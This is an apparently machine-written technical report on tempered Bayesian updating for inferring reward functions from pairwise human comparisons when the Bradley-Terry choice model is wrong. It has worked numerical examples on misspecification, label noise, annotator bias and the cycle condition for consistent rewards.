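# Tempered Bayesian updating for learning rewards from human feedback when the model of human choice is wrong

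## Background: inferring a reward from human choices

Tempered Bayesian updating is a variant of Bayes' rule that gives each observation less weight than usual. Statisticians use it when they doubt the model that connects their data to the quantity they want to learn. This doubt is justified in reward learning, the part of machine learning that infers from people's choices what they want a system to do. Every reward learning method assumes something about how people's wants lead to their choices, and people do not choose exactly as any simple formula predicts.

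### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function gives each behaviour a number, so it determines what the agent learns to do. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this function. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. They also describe failures of hand-written functions, such as agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, adopt the view that even a carefully written reward is only evidence about the intended reward. The intended reward is the function the learner should recover, and it represents what the person wants on reflection.

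Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward function with one that a computer infers from people's judgments. Developers use it to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. First, a pretrained model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point.

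In this report, a comparison is one human judgment about which of two options is better. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of comparisons, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources. The person prefers the second answer.

Comparisons are popular because picking the better of two answers often takes people much less effort than writing an ideal one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparing is also easier than assigning calibrated scores. But the judgments are fallible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that one of them may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues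 report that labellers who compared answers for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even after a screening procedure.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from verdicts to numbers, a learner needs a choice model: a rule that gives the probability of each human choice for a given reward function. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two options A and B with rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a person prefers A is

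$$P(A \succ B \mid r) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The log odds of preferring A equal the reward difference. The probability of preferring A is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the one that maximises the sum of $\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$ over all comparisons. If 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A, the best estimate of the reward difference is $\log(73/27)$, or about 0.99, because that value makes the predicted share equal to the observed one. Real datasets contain thousands of different pairs, and one reward function has to account for them all. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it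 is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, as Liu and colleagues show. In practice the features come from a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore reveal differences between rewards and never their absolute level.

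### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A fit of this kind returns one reward function and no indication of how far to trust it. Standard reward models, as *RewardUQ* (2026) puts it, neglect the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite dataset. A Bayesian learner keeps track of that uncertainty. It starts from a prior $p(r)$, which spreads belief over the possible reward functions before any data arrive. The choice model supplies the likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices under each function. Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

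$$p(r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{choice}_i \mid r),$$

where $D$ stands for the $n$ comparisons and the product form assumes that the choices are independent once the reward is fixed.

Suppose there are two possible reward functions. Under the first, A is worth 1 more than B, under the second it is worth 1 less, and the learner starts with even odds. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of the first function by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each vote for B divides them by the same factor. After one vote for A, the learner is 73% sure of the first function. Seven votes for A and three for B leave a surplus of four for A, so the odds are about 55 to 1 and the learner is 98% sure. The learner's confidence grows quickly, and every update assumes that the choice model is right about how much a vote reveals.

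A posterior can be used in ways that a single estimate can't. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards from demonstrations, which many reward functions can explain equally well. A posterior represents all of these functions, and designers can use it to build cautious policies or to decide what to ask next. The method in *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats a wide posterior as a warning that the observed behaviour fits many rewards. In a test reported in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the learner used its own uncertainty to pick the most informative pairs to compare. With 1,400 comparisons it predicted preferences better than standard RLHF did, although another reward model stood in for the human. All of these uses need a posterior whose width accurately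 reflects the uncertainty about the reward. But exact updating over rewards is often computationally intractable, as Jeon and colleagues note, and many projects settle for the single most likely reward function.

### The rationality coefficient

Some people choose more consistently than others, and some questions are easier to judge. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model allows for this with a rationality coefficient, $\beta \ge 0$, that multiplies the reward difference:

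$$P(A \succ B \mid r, \beta) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(A) - r(B)\,]\big).$$

At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person picks the option with the higher reward almost every time. The formula follows if the person perceives each option's reward with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever looks better. Jeon and colleagues instead derive it as the way of choosing that makes the fewest further assumptions about the person, given how far their choices fall short of the best available reward on average. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), learners usually hold $\beta$ fixed as a measure of how noisy the feedback is overall.

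Choices alone do not determine the coefficient $\beta$. A coefficient of 1 with a reward difference of 2 predicts that 88% of people choose A, and so does a coefficient of 2 with a difference of 1. Only the product of the two appears in the formula, so only the product can be estimated from choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows this formally using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how tightly data constrain a set of parameters. For a comparison in which both quantities are unknown, the matrix has rank one, so there is one equation for two unknowns. Separating them requires either outside knowledge, such as calibration questions for which the experimenter already knows the reward, or a convention about scale. For example, the model in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the reward weights sum to one and uses a separate temperature, the inverse of $\beta$,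 to account for the remaining scale.

An unknown $\beta$ matters little if every comparison shares it, because it rescales all the rewards together and leaves their order unchanged. But the inferred rewards can be wrong when $\beta$ varies from one comparison to the next. People may split evenly over two answers because they are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Xing points out that, under the standard model, an even split implies a small difference in reward in both cases.

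### Misspecification and the best-fitting reward

The choice model is misspecified when no reward function makes it match how people actually choose. In an example adapted from Xing, three answers have intended rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. People easily notice that B is better than C, but A's merits are subtle. In the table below, the middle column gives the share of people who choose the better answer in each pair, and the right-hand column gives the closest shares the Bradley-Terry model can produce when the three pairs are equally frequent.

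| Comparison | People's choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

In log odds, the observed shares are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. Adding the gaps from A to B and from B to C makes A worth 2.4 more than C, but the observed gap is 0.4, so no set of rewards matches all three shares. The fitted rewards are roughly 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks highest, although majorities prefer A to B and A to C, because B beats C so often that it has more total wins than A.

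That compromise is the best-fitting reward, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter. It minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another, from people's real choices to the model's predictions:

$$r^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{r}\; K(r), \qquad K(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\, q_x \log\frac{q_x}{p_x(r)} + (1 - q_x)\log\frac{1 - q_x}{1 - p_x(r)} \right].$$

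Here $q_x$ is the real probability that a person chooses the first option in comparison $x$, $p_x(r)$ is the model's probability under reward $r$, and the average weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the ordinary Bradley-Terry training objective, taken over the whole population of comparisons, differs from this average only by constants that do not depend on the reward. The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs are compared. In the three-answer example, a model fitted without the A–C comparisons would rank all three answers correctly.

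In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how far the best-fitting reward can be from the intended one in the related case where the reward is fitted to demonstrations by maximum likelihood. They prove that a human whose behaviour differs only very slightly from the assumed model can still lead the learner to infer a reward very far from the true one. Their proof uses an adversarially constructed human who deviates from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset. However, when the log probabilities of actions are strongly concave in the reward parameters, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average divergence between the model and the human. Many natural biases met this condition in their experiments.

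The learned reward can differ from the intended one even when the model fits people's choices perfectly. If people consistently favour concise answers regardless of merit, the Bradley-Terry model can include this preference in the reward and predict every choice correctly. The model is then not misspecified by the definition above, although its reward favours concision in a way that was not intended.

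### Where the posterior settles

A Bayesian learner with a wrong choice model does not stay undecided. Compare any two candidate rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Each comparison adds its own log likelihood ratio to the log odds between them, and over many independent comparisons the total approaches $n$ times its average:

$$\log\frac{p(r_1 \mid D)}{p(r_2 \mid D)} \;\approx\; \log\frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)} + n\,\big[K(r_2) - K(r_1)\big].$$

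The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the other term grows with the data. With enough data, the posterior therefore concentrates on the reward with the smaller divergence, however slight the difference, even if that is not the intended reward.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values even when the model is wrong. That set can contain more than one point, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any fixed distribution over it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, study the case where a single value $\theta^*$ minimises the expected value of $\log(p_0/p_\theta)$, where $p_0$ is the true distribution of the data and $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution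 at parameter $\theta$. In reward learning, $\theta^*$ is the best-fitting reward. The posterior shrinks to $\theta^*$ if the prior gives some weight to values near it, the model is smooth there, and the data can in principle rule out distant values. The posterior also approaches a bell curve whose centre is right for $\theta^*$ but whose width may be wrong, so a region holding 95% of the posterior can contain $\theta^*$ much more or much less often than 95% of the time.

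These conditions matter because prior weight near the best-fitting distribution does not guarantee that the posterior concentrates there, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by example in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews simulations in which the posterior failed to concentrate at the best-fitting parameter because the model's set of distributions was not convex, meaning that some mixtures of its members fell outside it. The assumption of a single minimiser is hard to justify for neural reward models, since many settings of their weights produce the same rewards. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, establish concentration even for models with infinitely many parameters, so a model's size does not in principle prevent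 it.

In the three-answer example, the conditions hold once C's reward is set to zero. With a flat prior and 10,000 comparisons, divided equally among the three pairs and with choices split in the proportions given in the table, the posterior probability that A's reward exceeds B's is less than one in 10,000. More data of the same kind would strengthen this error.

Tempering slows this process by raising the likelihood to a power, usually below one, so that 10,000 comparisons might count as much as 1,000. The learner will then take longer to become sure that B is the best answer, but it may never come to favour A. It is therefore unclear whether trusting each choice less gives a better reward when the choice model is wrong, or only a less certain one.

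## Writing down the tempered update

A learner that tempers keeps the prior and the choice model of ordinary Bayesian updating. It changes only how much each comparison counts.

### The power posterior

The power posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to an exponent $\eta$:

$$p_\eta(r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{choice}_i \mid r)^{\eta}.$$

This is the ordinary posterior when $\eta = 1$ and the prior when $\eta = 0$. When $\eta$ is very large, the posterior concentrates around the maximum likelihood estimate (Carmona and Nicholls, 2020, *Semi-Modular Inference*). Many statisticians call $\eta$ the learning rate, and *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2023) lists three older names for the construction: power prior, data-modified prior and power likelihood.

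The effect is easiest to follow in the log odds between two candidate rewards:

$$\log\frac{p_\eta(r_1 \mid D)}{p_\eta(r_2 \mid D)} = \log\frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)} + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(\text{choice}_i \mid r_1)}{P(\text{choice}_i \mid r_2)}.$$

In the earlier voting example with two candidate rewards, ordinary updating gave odds of 55 to 1, or log odds of 4. With $\eta = 0.5$, the log odds are 2, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the learner is 88% sure of the first reward instead of 98%. The evidence still favors the first reward, because multiplying the log odds by a positive number cannot change their sign.

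### From likelihood to loss

A Gibbs posterior does not need a choice model. It needs a loss $\ell(r; x)$, a number that measures how badly reward $r$ accounts for comparison $x$. Writing $L_n(r)$ for the total loss over $n$ comparisons, the Gibbs posterior is

$$p_\eta(r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(r)\, \exp\{-\eta\, L_n(r)\}.$$

If the loss is log loss, the negative log probability of the choice, this formula gives the power posterior again, so every power posterior is a Gibbs posterior. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log loss equals $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the rejected one. This is the logistic loss. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2020) shows the two posteriors side by side, with logistic loss as one of its examples. A Gibbs posterior with a loss other than log loss, such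 as one that limits the influence of a single odd choice, may not match any choice model.

The best-known argument for the exponential form is in *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016). The learner's target is the parameter value with the smallest average loss over the whole population, and the prior expresses beliefs about that value. For log loss, the target is the best-fitting reward, so the argument is about how to form beliefs about that reward, not the intended one.

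New data should change those beliefs, so there must be some rule $\psi$ that turns a loss and a prior into a posterior. Bissiri and colleagues require the rule to be coherent: updating on two comparisons in turn must give the same result as updating on both together,

$$\psi\{\ell(r; x_2),\, \psi\{\ell(r; x_1),\, p(r)\}\} = \psi\{\ell(r; x_1) + \ell(r; x_2),\, p(r)\}.$$

They add four milder conditions. A loss that is the same for every candidate leaves the prior unchanged. Adding a constant to every candidate's loss does not change the posterior. Raising the loss of some candidates lowers their posterior probability. Narrowing the prior to a subset of candidates and then updating gives the same result as updating first and then narrowing. They prove that only the exponential rule meets all of these conditions.

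Three candidates are enough to show why. Suppose $r_2$ and $r_3$ have the same loss, and the loss of $r_1$ is higher by $d$. The data cannot distinguish $r_2$ from $r_3$, so if $r_2$ was five times as probable as $r_3$ before the update, it still is afterwards. The odds of $r_1$ against $r_3$ are therefore five times the odds of $r_1$ against $r_2$, both before and after. Since the difference in loss is $d$ for both pairs, the rule can treat them consistently only if it multiplies the prior odds by a factor $g(d)$ that does not depend on the prior. Coherence then requires $g(d_1 + d_2) = g(d_1)\,g(d_2)$, and the only decreasing functions with this property are $g(d) = e^{-\eta d}$ with $\eta > 0$.

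The conditions allow any positive constant $\eta$, including values above 1, so coherence gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 1. Bissiri and colleagues nevertheless set it to 1 for log loss, whether or not the model is right. They see a problem of scale only with other losses, which an analyst could multiply by any positive number. Two of them, Holmes and Walker, later took a different view in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017). They treat the exponent $\eta$ as a free parameter that appears as soon as the model is wrong, and they propose a way to set it. The later view is more convincing, because the natural scale of log loss comes from taking the choice probabilities literally.

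### Expected loss plus divergence from the prior

The same posterior is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions $q$ over rewards, it is the one that minimises expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior:

$$p_\eta(\cdot \mid D) = \arg\min_{q} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[L_n(r)\big] + \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \right\}.$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The minimizer is $p_\eta$ because the quantity in braces equals $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\eta)$ plus a term that does not involve $q$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $q$ is $p_\eta$. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) credit this view of Bayes' rule to Csiszár in 1975 and to Donsker and Varadhan in 1983.

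In this form, $1/\eta$ is the weight on divergence from the prior. In the voting example, going from 88% to 98% confidence in the first reward lowers the expected loss by about 0.40 and adds about 0.28 to the divergence. At $\eta = 1$, the drop in loss outweighs the added divergence. At $\eta = 0.5$, the divergence counts double, so the penalty rises by about 0.55, which is more than the drop in loss, and the best distribution stays at 88%. Without the divergence term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the reward with the lowest loss.

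In *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2012), Bissiri and Walker derive the choice of Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty from a decision problem. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) restates the result that, if losses add up and the update must be coherent for every prior, loss and dataset, Kullback–Leibler is the only divergence in a broad family that works.

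McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, also arrive at the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but they start from the condition that the solution to a problem made of independent parts should split into independent parts. They warn that this condition does not single out Kullback-Leibler when a problem has no such parts, as with ranking losses. Learning from comparisons often has this difficulty. In the earlier three-answer example, each answer appears in two of the three pairs, so a learner cannot fit the pairs separately. For reward learning, the stronger argument for Kullback-Leibler is therefore the requirement that updates agree whatever the order or grouping of the data.

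### Where the exponent came from

Nothing so far gives a reason to use an exponent below 1. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) trace the Gibbs posterior back at least to Vovk in 1990 and name several researchers who arrived at the exponent independently, most of whom were not trying to repair a wrong model.

In 1991, Barron and Cover studied minimum description length, which selects the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Their general consistency theorems hold for any exponent below 1 but need extra assumptions at exactly 1. In *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, Zhang analysed estimators that trade fit against a Kullback-Leibler penalty and derived finite-sample bounds for both minimum description length and Bayesian posteriors. Grünwald and van Ommen report that Zhang also gave an example in which the posterior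 behaves anomalously at an exponent of 1.

Another early motive was to stop the posterior from following the data too closely. *Empirical Bayes inference in sparse high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2023) links this concern to Walker and Hjort's work from the early 2000s. It arises when an analyst uses the data to construct the prior and then again in the likelihood. The same work shows that a power posterior equals an ordinary posterior whose prior is $p(r)$ times the likelihood raised to the power $-(1-\eta)$. When $\eta < 1$, this modified prior penalises the rewards that fit the data best.

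According to Grünwald and van Ommen, Grünwald first connected tempering to misspecification in 2011 and 2012. Barron and Cover's theorems work with an exponent barely below 1, but the best exponent in Grünwald and van Ommen's misspecified regressions was much smaller.

Some researchers temper for reasons unrelated to misspecification. Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, assume that the true model of the environment is among the learner's candidates. They still use an exponent of at most 1/2 on the likelihood of observations, rather than the 1 used in Vovk's aggregating algorithm, because the smaller exponent gives a stronger guarantee on estimation error.

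### How many comparisons the data count for

Suppose people compare A with B $n$ times and a share $\hat q$ of them choose A. Writing $\Delta$ for $r(A) - r(B)$, the logarithm of the tempered likelihood is

$$\eta n \big[\, \hat q \log \sigma(\beta\Delta) + (1 - \hat q) \log(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)) \,\big].$$

If every pair and every choice keeps its share of the dataset, the posterior depends on the exponent $\eta$ and the number of comparisons $n$ only through their product. With $\eta = 0.5$, 100 comparisons that split 75 to 25 give the same posterior as ordinary updating on 50 comparisons that split 37.5 to 12.5. The optimisation form shows the same dependence, since dividing it by $n$ gives the average loss plus a divergence penalty with weight $1/(\eta n)$. When the data outweigh the prior, tempering multiplies posterior standard deviations by about $1/\sqrt{\eta}$, which makes them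 41% larger at $\eta = 0.5$ and about three times as large at $\eta = 0.1$.

When the prior influences the estimate, tempering also moves the estimate towards the prior. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) gives an example in which the observations are normal with known variance $s^2$ and their mean has a standard normal prior. The posterior mean is the sample average multiplied by $\eta n/(s^2 + \eta n)$. With ten observations and a variance of 1, the multiplier is 0.91 under ordinary updating and 0.5 at $\eta = 0.1$.

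A fixed exponent reduces the effective number of comparisons but sets no limit on it. At $\eta = 0.1$, a million comparisons still count as 100,000. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive an exponent that does set a limit. They suppose that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of clean data that would fit the model. Their learner therefore conditions on the clean data being close to the recorded data, without assuming that the two are identical. The result is approximately a power posterior with an effective sample size of

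$$\frac{1}{1/n + 1/\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ allows for more corruption. In their example, a laboratory repeats an experiment with two possible outcomes and wants to know whether the success rate is exactly one half. Corruption may shift the observed rate by about 0.02, which leads to $\alpha = 1250$. A thousand observations then count as 556, ten thousand count as 1,111, and no dataset ever counts as more than 1,250.

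Miller and Dunson simulated a case in which the true rate was 0.5 and corruption raised the recorded rate to 0.51. The ordinary posterior eventually gave 0.5 a probability near zero, while the coarsened posterior continued to give it a high probability. When the recorded rate was 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also gave 0.5 a low probability once there were enough data.

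With this limit, the update is no longer coherent in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues, because the exponent is now $\alpha/(\alpha + n)$, which falls as $n$ grows. Tempering two batches of 1,000 observations separately would give them the weight of 1,111 observations in total, but tempering all 2,000 together gives them the weight of 769. The learner must therefore keep all its data, or at least a sufficient summary of them, and recompute the posterior as more arrive. Miller and Dunson's justification does not depend on this kind of coherence, because they present their posterior as ordinary conditioning on limited information.

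### The exponent and the rationality coefficient

The exponent $\eta$ is easy to confuse with the rationality coefficient $\beta$, because lowering either one expresses less trust in people's choices and writers call both an "inverse temperature". Symbols also vary between papers. Lee and colleagues, for example, use $\eta$ for the exponent but $\beta$ for a parameter of a robust loss, which is unrelated to human rationality.

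In the voting example, setting either $\beta$ or $\eta$ to 0.5 reduces the log odds from 4 to 2. The parameters are interchangeable here only because the two candidate rewards have gaps of the same size, $+1$ and $-1$. When the gaps differ in size, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)^\eta$ and $\sigma(\eta\beta\Delta)$ lead to different posteriors.

The two expressions differ by a normalising factor. If $\eta$ is below 1, the tempered probabilities of choosing A and choosing B, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)^\eta$ and $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)^\eta$, add up to more than 1. Dividing the first by their sum gives $\sigma(\eta\beta\Delta)$. Lowering $\beta$ to $\eta\beta$ is therefore the same as tempering the probabilities and then rescaling them to sum to 1. The rescaling affects the posterior because the sum varies with the reward difference. With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the sum is 1.41 when the options are equally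 good, 1.37 when the difference is 1.10, and close to 1 when the difference is very large.

McAlinn and Takanashi prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior, with the same prior and some likelihood, only if the sum of $e^{-\eta\ell}$ over all possible observations is the same for every parameter value. The tempered Bradley-Terry model does not meet this condition except in special cases like the voting example. In their terms, its posterior is a "decision posterior", a distribution that someone chooses because it balances fit against distance from the prior, rather than a conditional belief derived from a joint probability model of rewards and choices.

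For normal data with known variance, tempering is equivalent to assuming a larger variance, so Lee and colleagues describe their normal example as standard Bayesian inference with a rescaled likelihood. The equivalence no longer holds if the variance is unknown. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the tempering exponent and the inverse variance are then interchangeable in the exponential term of the regression likelihood, but not in the factor in front of it.

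The normalising factor also helps to explain why, as Carmona and Nicholls emphasise, a learner should not put a prior on $\eta$ and infer it from the data. Every choice probability is below 1, so a smaller exponent always makes the tempered likelihood larger, and a learner that maximised it would set $\eta$ to zero. Normalising the probabilities first would avoid this, but it would make $\eta$ part of the rationality coefficient, which a learner cannot separate from the scale of the rewards using choices alone.

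The next table gives the slope and curvature of the log likelihood as functions of $\Delta$ when a person chooses A. The slope measures how strongly that choice pushes the estimated gap up, and the curvature determines how tightly the choice constrains the gap.

| | Tempered: $\sigma(\beta\Delta)^{\eta}$ | Lower coefficient: $\sigma(\eta\beta\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | $\eta\beta\,[1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)]$ | $\eta\beta\,[1 - \sigma(\eta\beta\Delta)]$ |
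| Curvature | $-\eta\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)[1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)]$ | $-\eta^2\beta^2\,\sigma(\eta\beta\Delta)[1 - \sigma(\eta\beta\Delta)]$ |

At $\Delta = 0$ both slopes equal $\eta\beta/2$, so the first vote pushes the estimate equally hard. The curvatures differ by a factor of $\eta$, however, so the slopes separate as the gap widens. With $\beta = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and a gap of 2, another vote for A has a slope of 0.06 under tempering and 0.13 under the lower coefficient. The lower coefficient assumes that the person chooses more noisily. Such a person would favour A consistently only if A were much better, so each further vote for A is stronger evidence of a large gap than it is under tempering.

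With a flat prior, the estimated gap is the value of $\Delta$ at which the slopes of the choices' log-likelihoods add up to zero. Tempering multiplies every slope by the same exponent, which cancels out and leaves the condition $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = \hat q$. Lowering the coefficient to $\eta\beta$ changes the condition to $\sigma(\eta\beta\Delta) = \hat q$, which makes the estimated gap $1/\eta$ times as large.

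Suppose 75 of 100 people choose A and the prior is flat. The estimated gap is $\log(0.75/0.25)/\beta$. The curvature of the log posterior at that point gives a standard deviation of $1/\big(\beta\sqrt{100\,\eta \times 0.75 \times 0.25}\big)$.

| Setting | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Gap divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta = 1$, $\beta = 1$ | 1.10 | 0.23 | 4.8 |
| $\eta = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ | 1.10 | 0.33 | 3.4 |
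| $\eta = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 2.20 | 0.46 | 4.8 |

Halving the exponent leaves the estimate at 1.10 but makes the learner less sure of it. Halving the rationality coefficient instead doubles both the estimate and its standard deviation, so the learner is just as confident as before that A is better and still predicts that 75% of people will choose A.

Lowering $\beta$ therefore doesn't make the learner more cautious, at least when the prior is flat and every comparison shares the same coefficient. Halving $\beta$ doubles the learned rewards and leaves the learner just as sure which option is better. In RLHF, doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the language model would move further from its starting point based on the same 100 choices.

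## Finding out how the choice model is wrong

With enough data, the posterior settles on the best-fitting reward, so the main thing to find out about an error in the choice model is whether it changes which reward fits best. Some errors do, while others only make the data look more informative than they are, so the learner becomes overconfident about roughly the right reward.

The differences are easiest to see in log odds. If people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the log odds $\lambda_{AB}$ that they choose A over B would equal $\beta\,[R^*(A) - R^*(B)]$ for every pair, where $R^*$ is the intended reward.

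### Errors that change the scale or the amount of evidence

A wrong value of β only rescales the rewards, as long as every comparison shares the same coefficient. If a logging fault instead stores every label $k$ times, the share of people choosing A in each pair and the best-fitting reward stay the same, but the correct likelihood is raised to the power $k$. Ordinary updating then counts $n$ comparisons as $kn$. Tempering with an exponent of $1/k$ would correct this error exactly.

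Correlated labels are a milder and more common form of duplicated labels. Suppose five people label each pair after reading the same guidelines, and any two of their labels have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the share choosing A is then twice what it would be with independent labels ($1 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2$), so 100 labels carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Pairs with more duplicates also get more weight in the fit, which can shift the best-fitting reward a little, but only when no reward fits all the pairs at once.

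### Errors that can move the best-fitting reward

People sometimes misread a question or press the wrong button. Suppose such mistakes reverse 10% of the labels for every pair. A true share of $q$ for A then becomes a recorded share of $0.1 + 0.8q$. For two options with similar rewards, this is almost the same as multiplying $\beta$ by 0.8. The distortion is greater for options whose rewards are far apart, because the recorded share can't exceed 90%, so the log odds can't exceed 2.2.

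Flipped labels therefore shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, which can change the order of the rewards. For example, four answers A, B, C and D might have intended rewards of 4, 3.5, 2 and 0, in a dataset that contains only three of the six possible pairs.

| Comparison | Intended gap | Log odds after 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| A over D | 4 | 2.05 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| C over D | 2 | 1.42 |

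The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly with rewards of 0 for D, 1.42 for C, 2.54 for B and 2.05 for A, so B now ranks above A. The reversal depends on the missing pairs. If the dataset included all six pairs equally often, the fitted rewards would be in the same order as total wins, and A would come first.

A rationality coefficient that differs between comparisons can do the same, and large differences do occur. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, Xing knew the true gap in every trial and could estimate each person's coefficient, which ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Comparing bars is a different task from comparing essays, but preference datasets also pool the choices of people who differ in care and skill.

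Pooling different people's choices is enough to break the Bradley-Terry model, even if each person follows it exactly. Two people, one from each end of that range, choose the better option 77% of the time on average when the gap is 1, which is a log odds of 1.23. When the gap is 2, the model predicts that the log odds will double to 2.46, but the two people choose the better option 85% of the time, which is a log odds of only 1.76. The fitted ranking is still correct if both people label every pair equally often, but it may be wrong if the careful person labels some pairs and the careless one labels others. Uneven labeling of this kind put B ahead of A in the earlier three-answer example.

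Systematic bias towards some feature of an answer is harder to notice. Suppose annotators in effect add a bonus $b(A)$ to each answer for its length, or for agreeing with whoever asked the question. Then

$$\lambda_{AB} = \beta\,[R^*(A) - R^*(B)] + b(A) - b(B),$$

so the learner recovers $\beta R^* + b$. As in the earlier example of people who favour concise answers, the model fits perfectly. With $\beta = 1$, if 200 extra words are worth 0.5, a longer answer will outrank any shorter one that is better by less than 0.5.

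Some biases come from the comparison rather than from either answer. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for position in its Bradley-Terry model, since people may favour whichever answer they see first. If coming first adds 0.3 to the log odds that answer A is chosen, coming second subtracts 0.3. Averaging A's log odds over the two orders removes the bias, so this error is easy to fix if the dataset shows each pair in both orders.

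### The cycle condition

Xing gives an exact condition for some reward function to fit people's choices. For any three options that people have compared with one another, the log odds around the cycle must add up to zero:

$$\lambda_{AB} + \lambda_{BC} + \lambda_{CA} = 0.$$

The same must hold for every longer cycle. The result assumes that the comparisons link all the options and that no choice is certain.

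The condition is necessary because, if a reward fits, each log odds is a difference between two rewards, and the differences around a cycle cancel. To show that it is also sufficient, we give one reference option a reward of zero and give every other option a reward equal to the sum of the log odds along any path of comparisons from it to the reference option. If all the cycle sums are zero, every path gives the same number, so the rewards are consistent.

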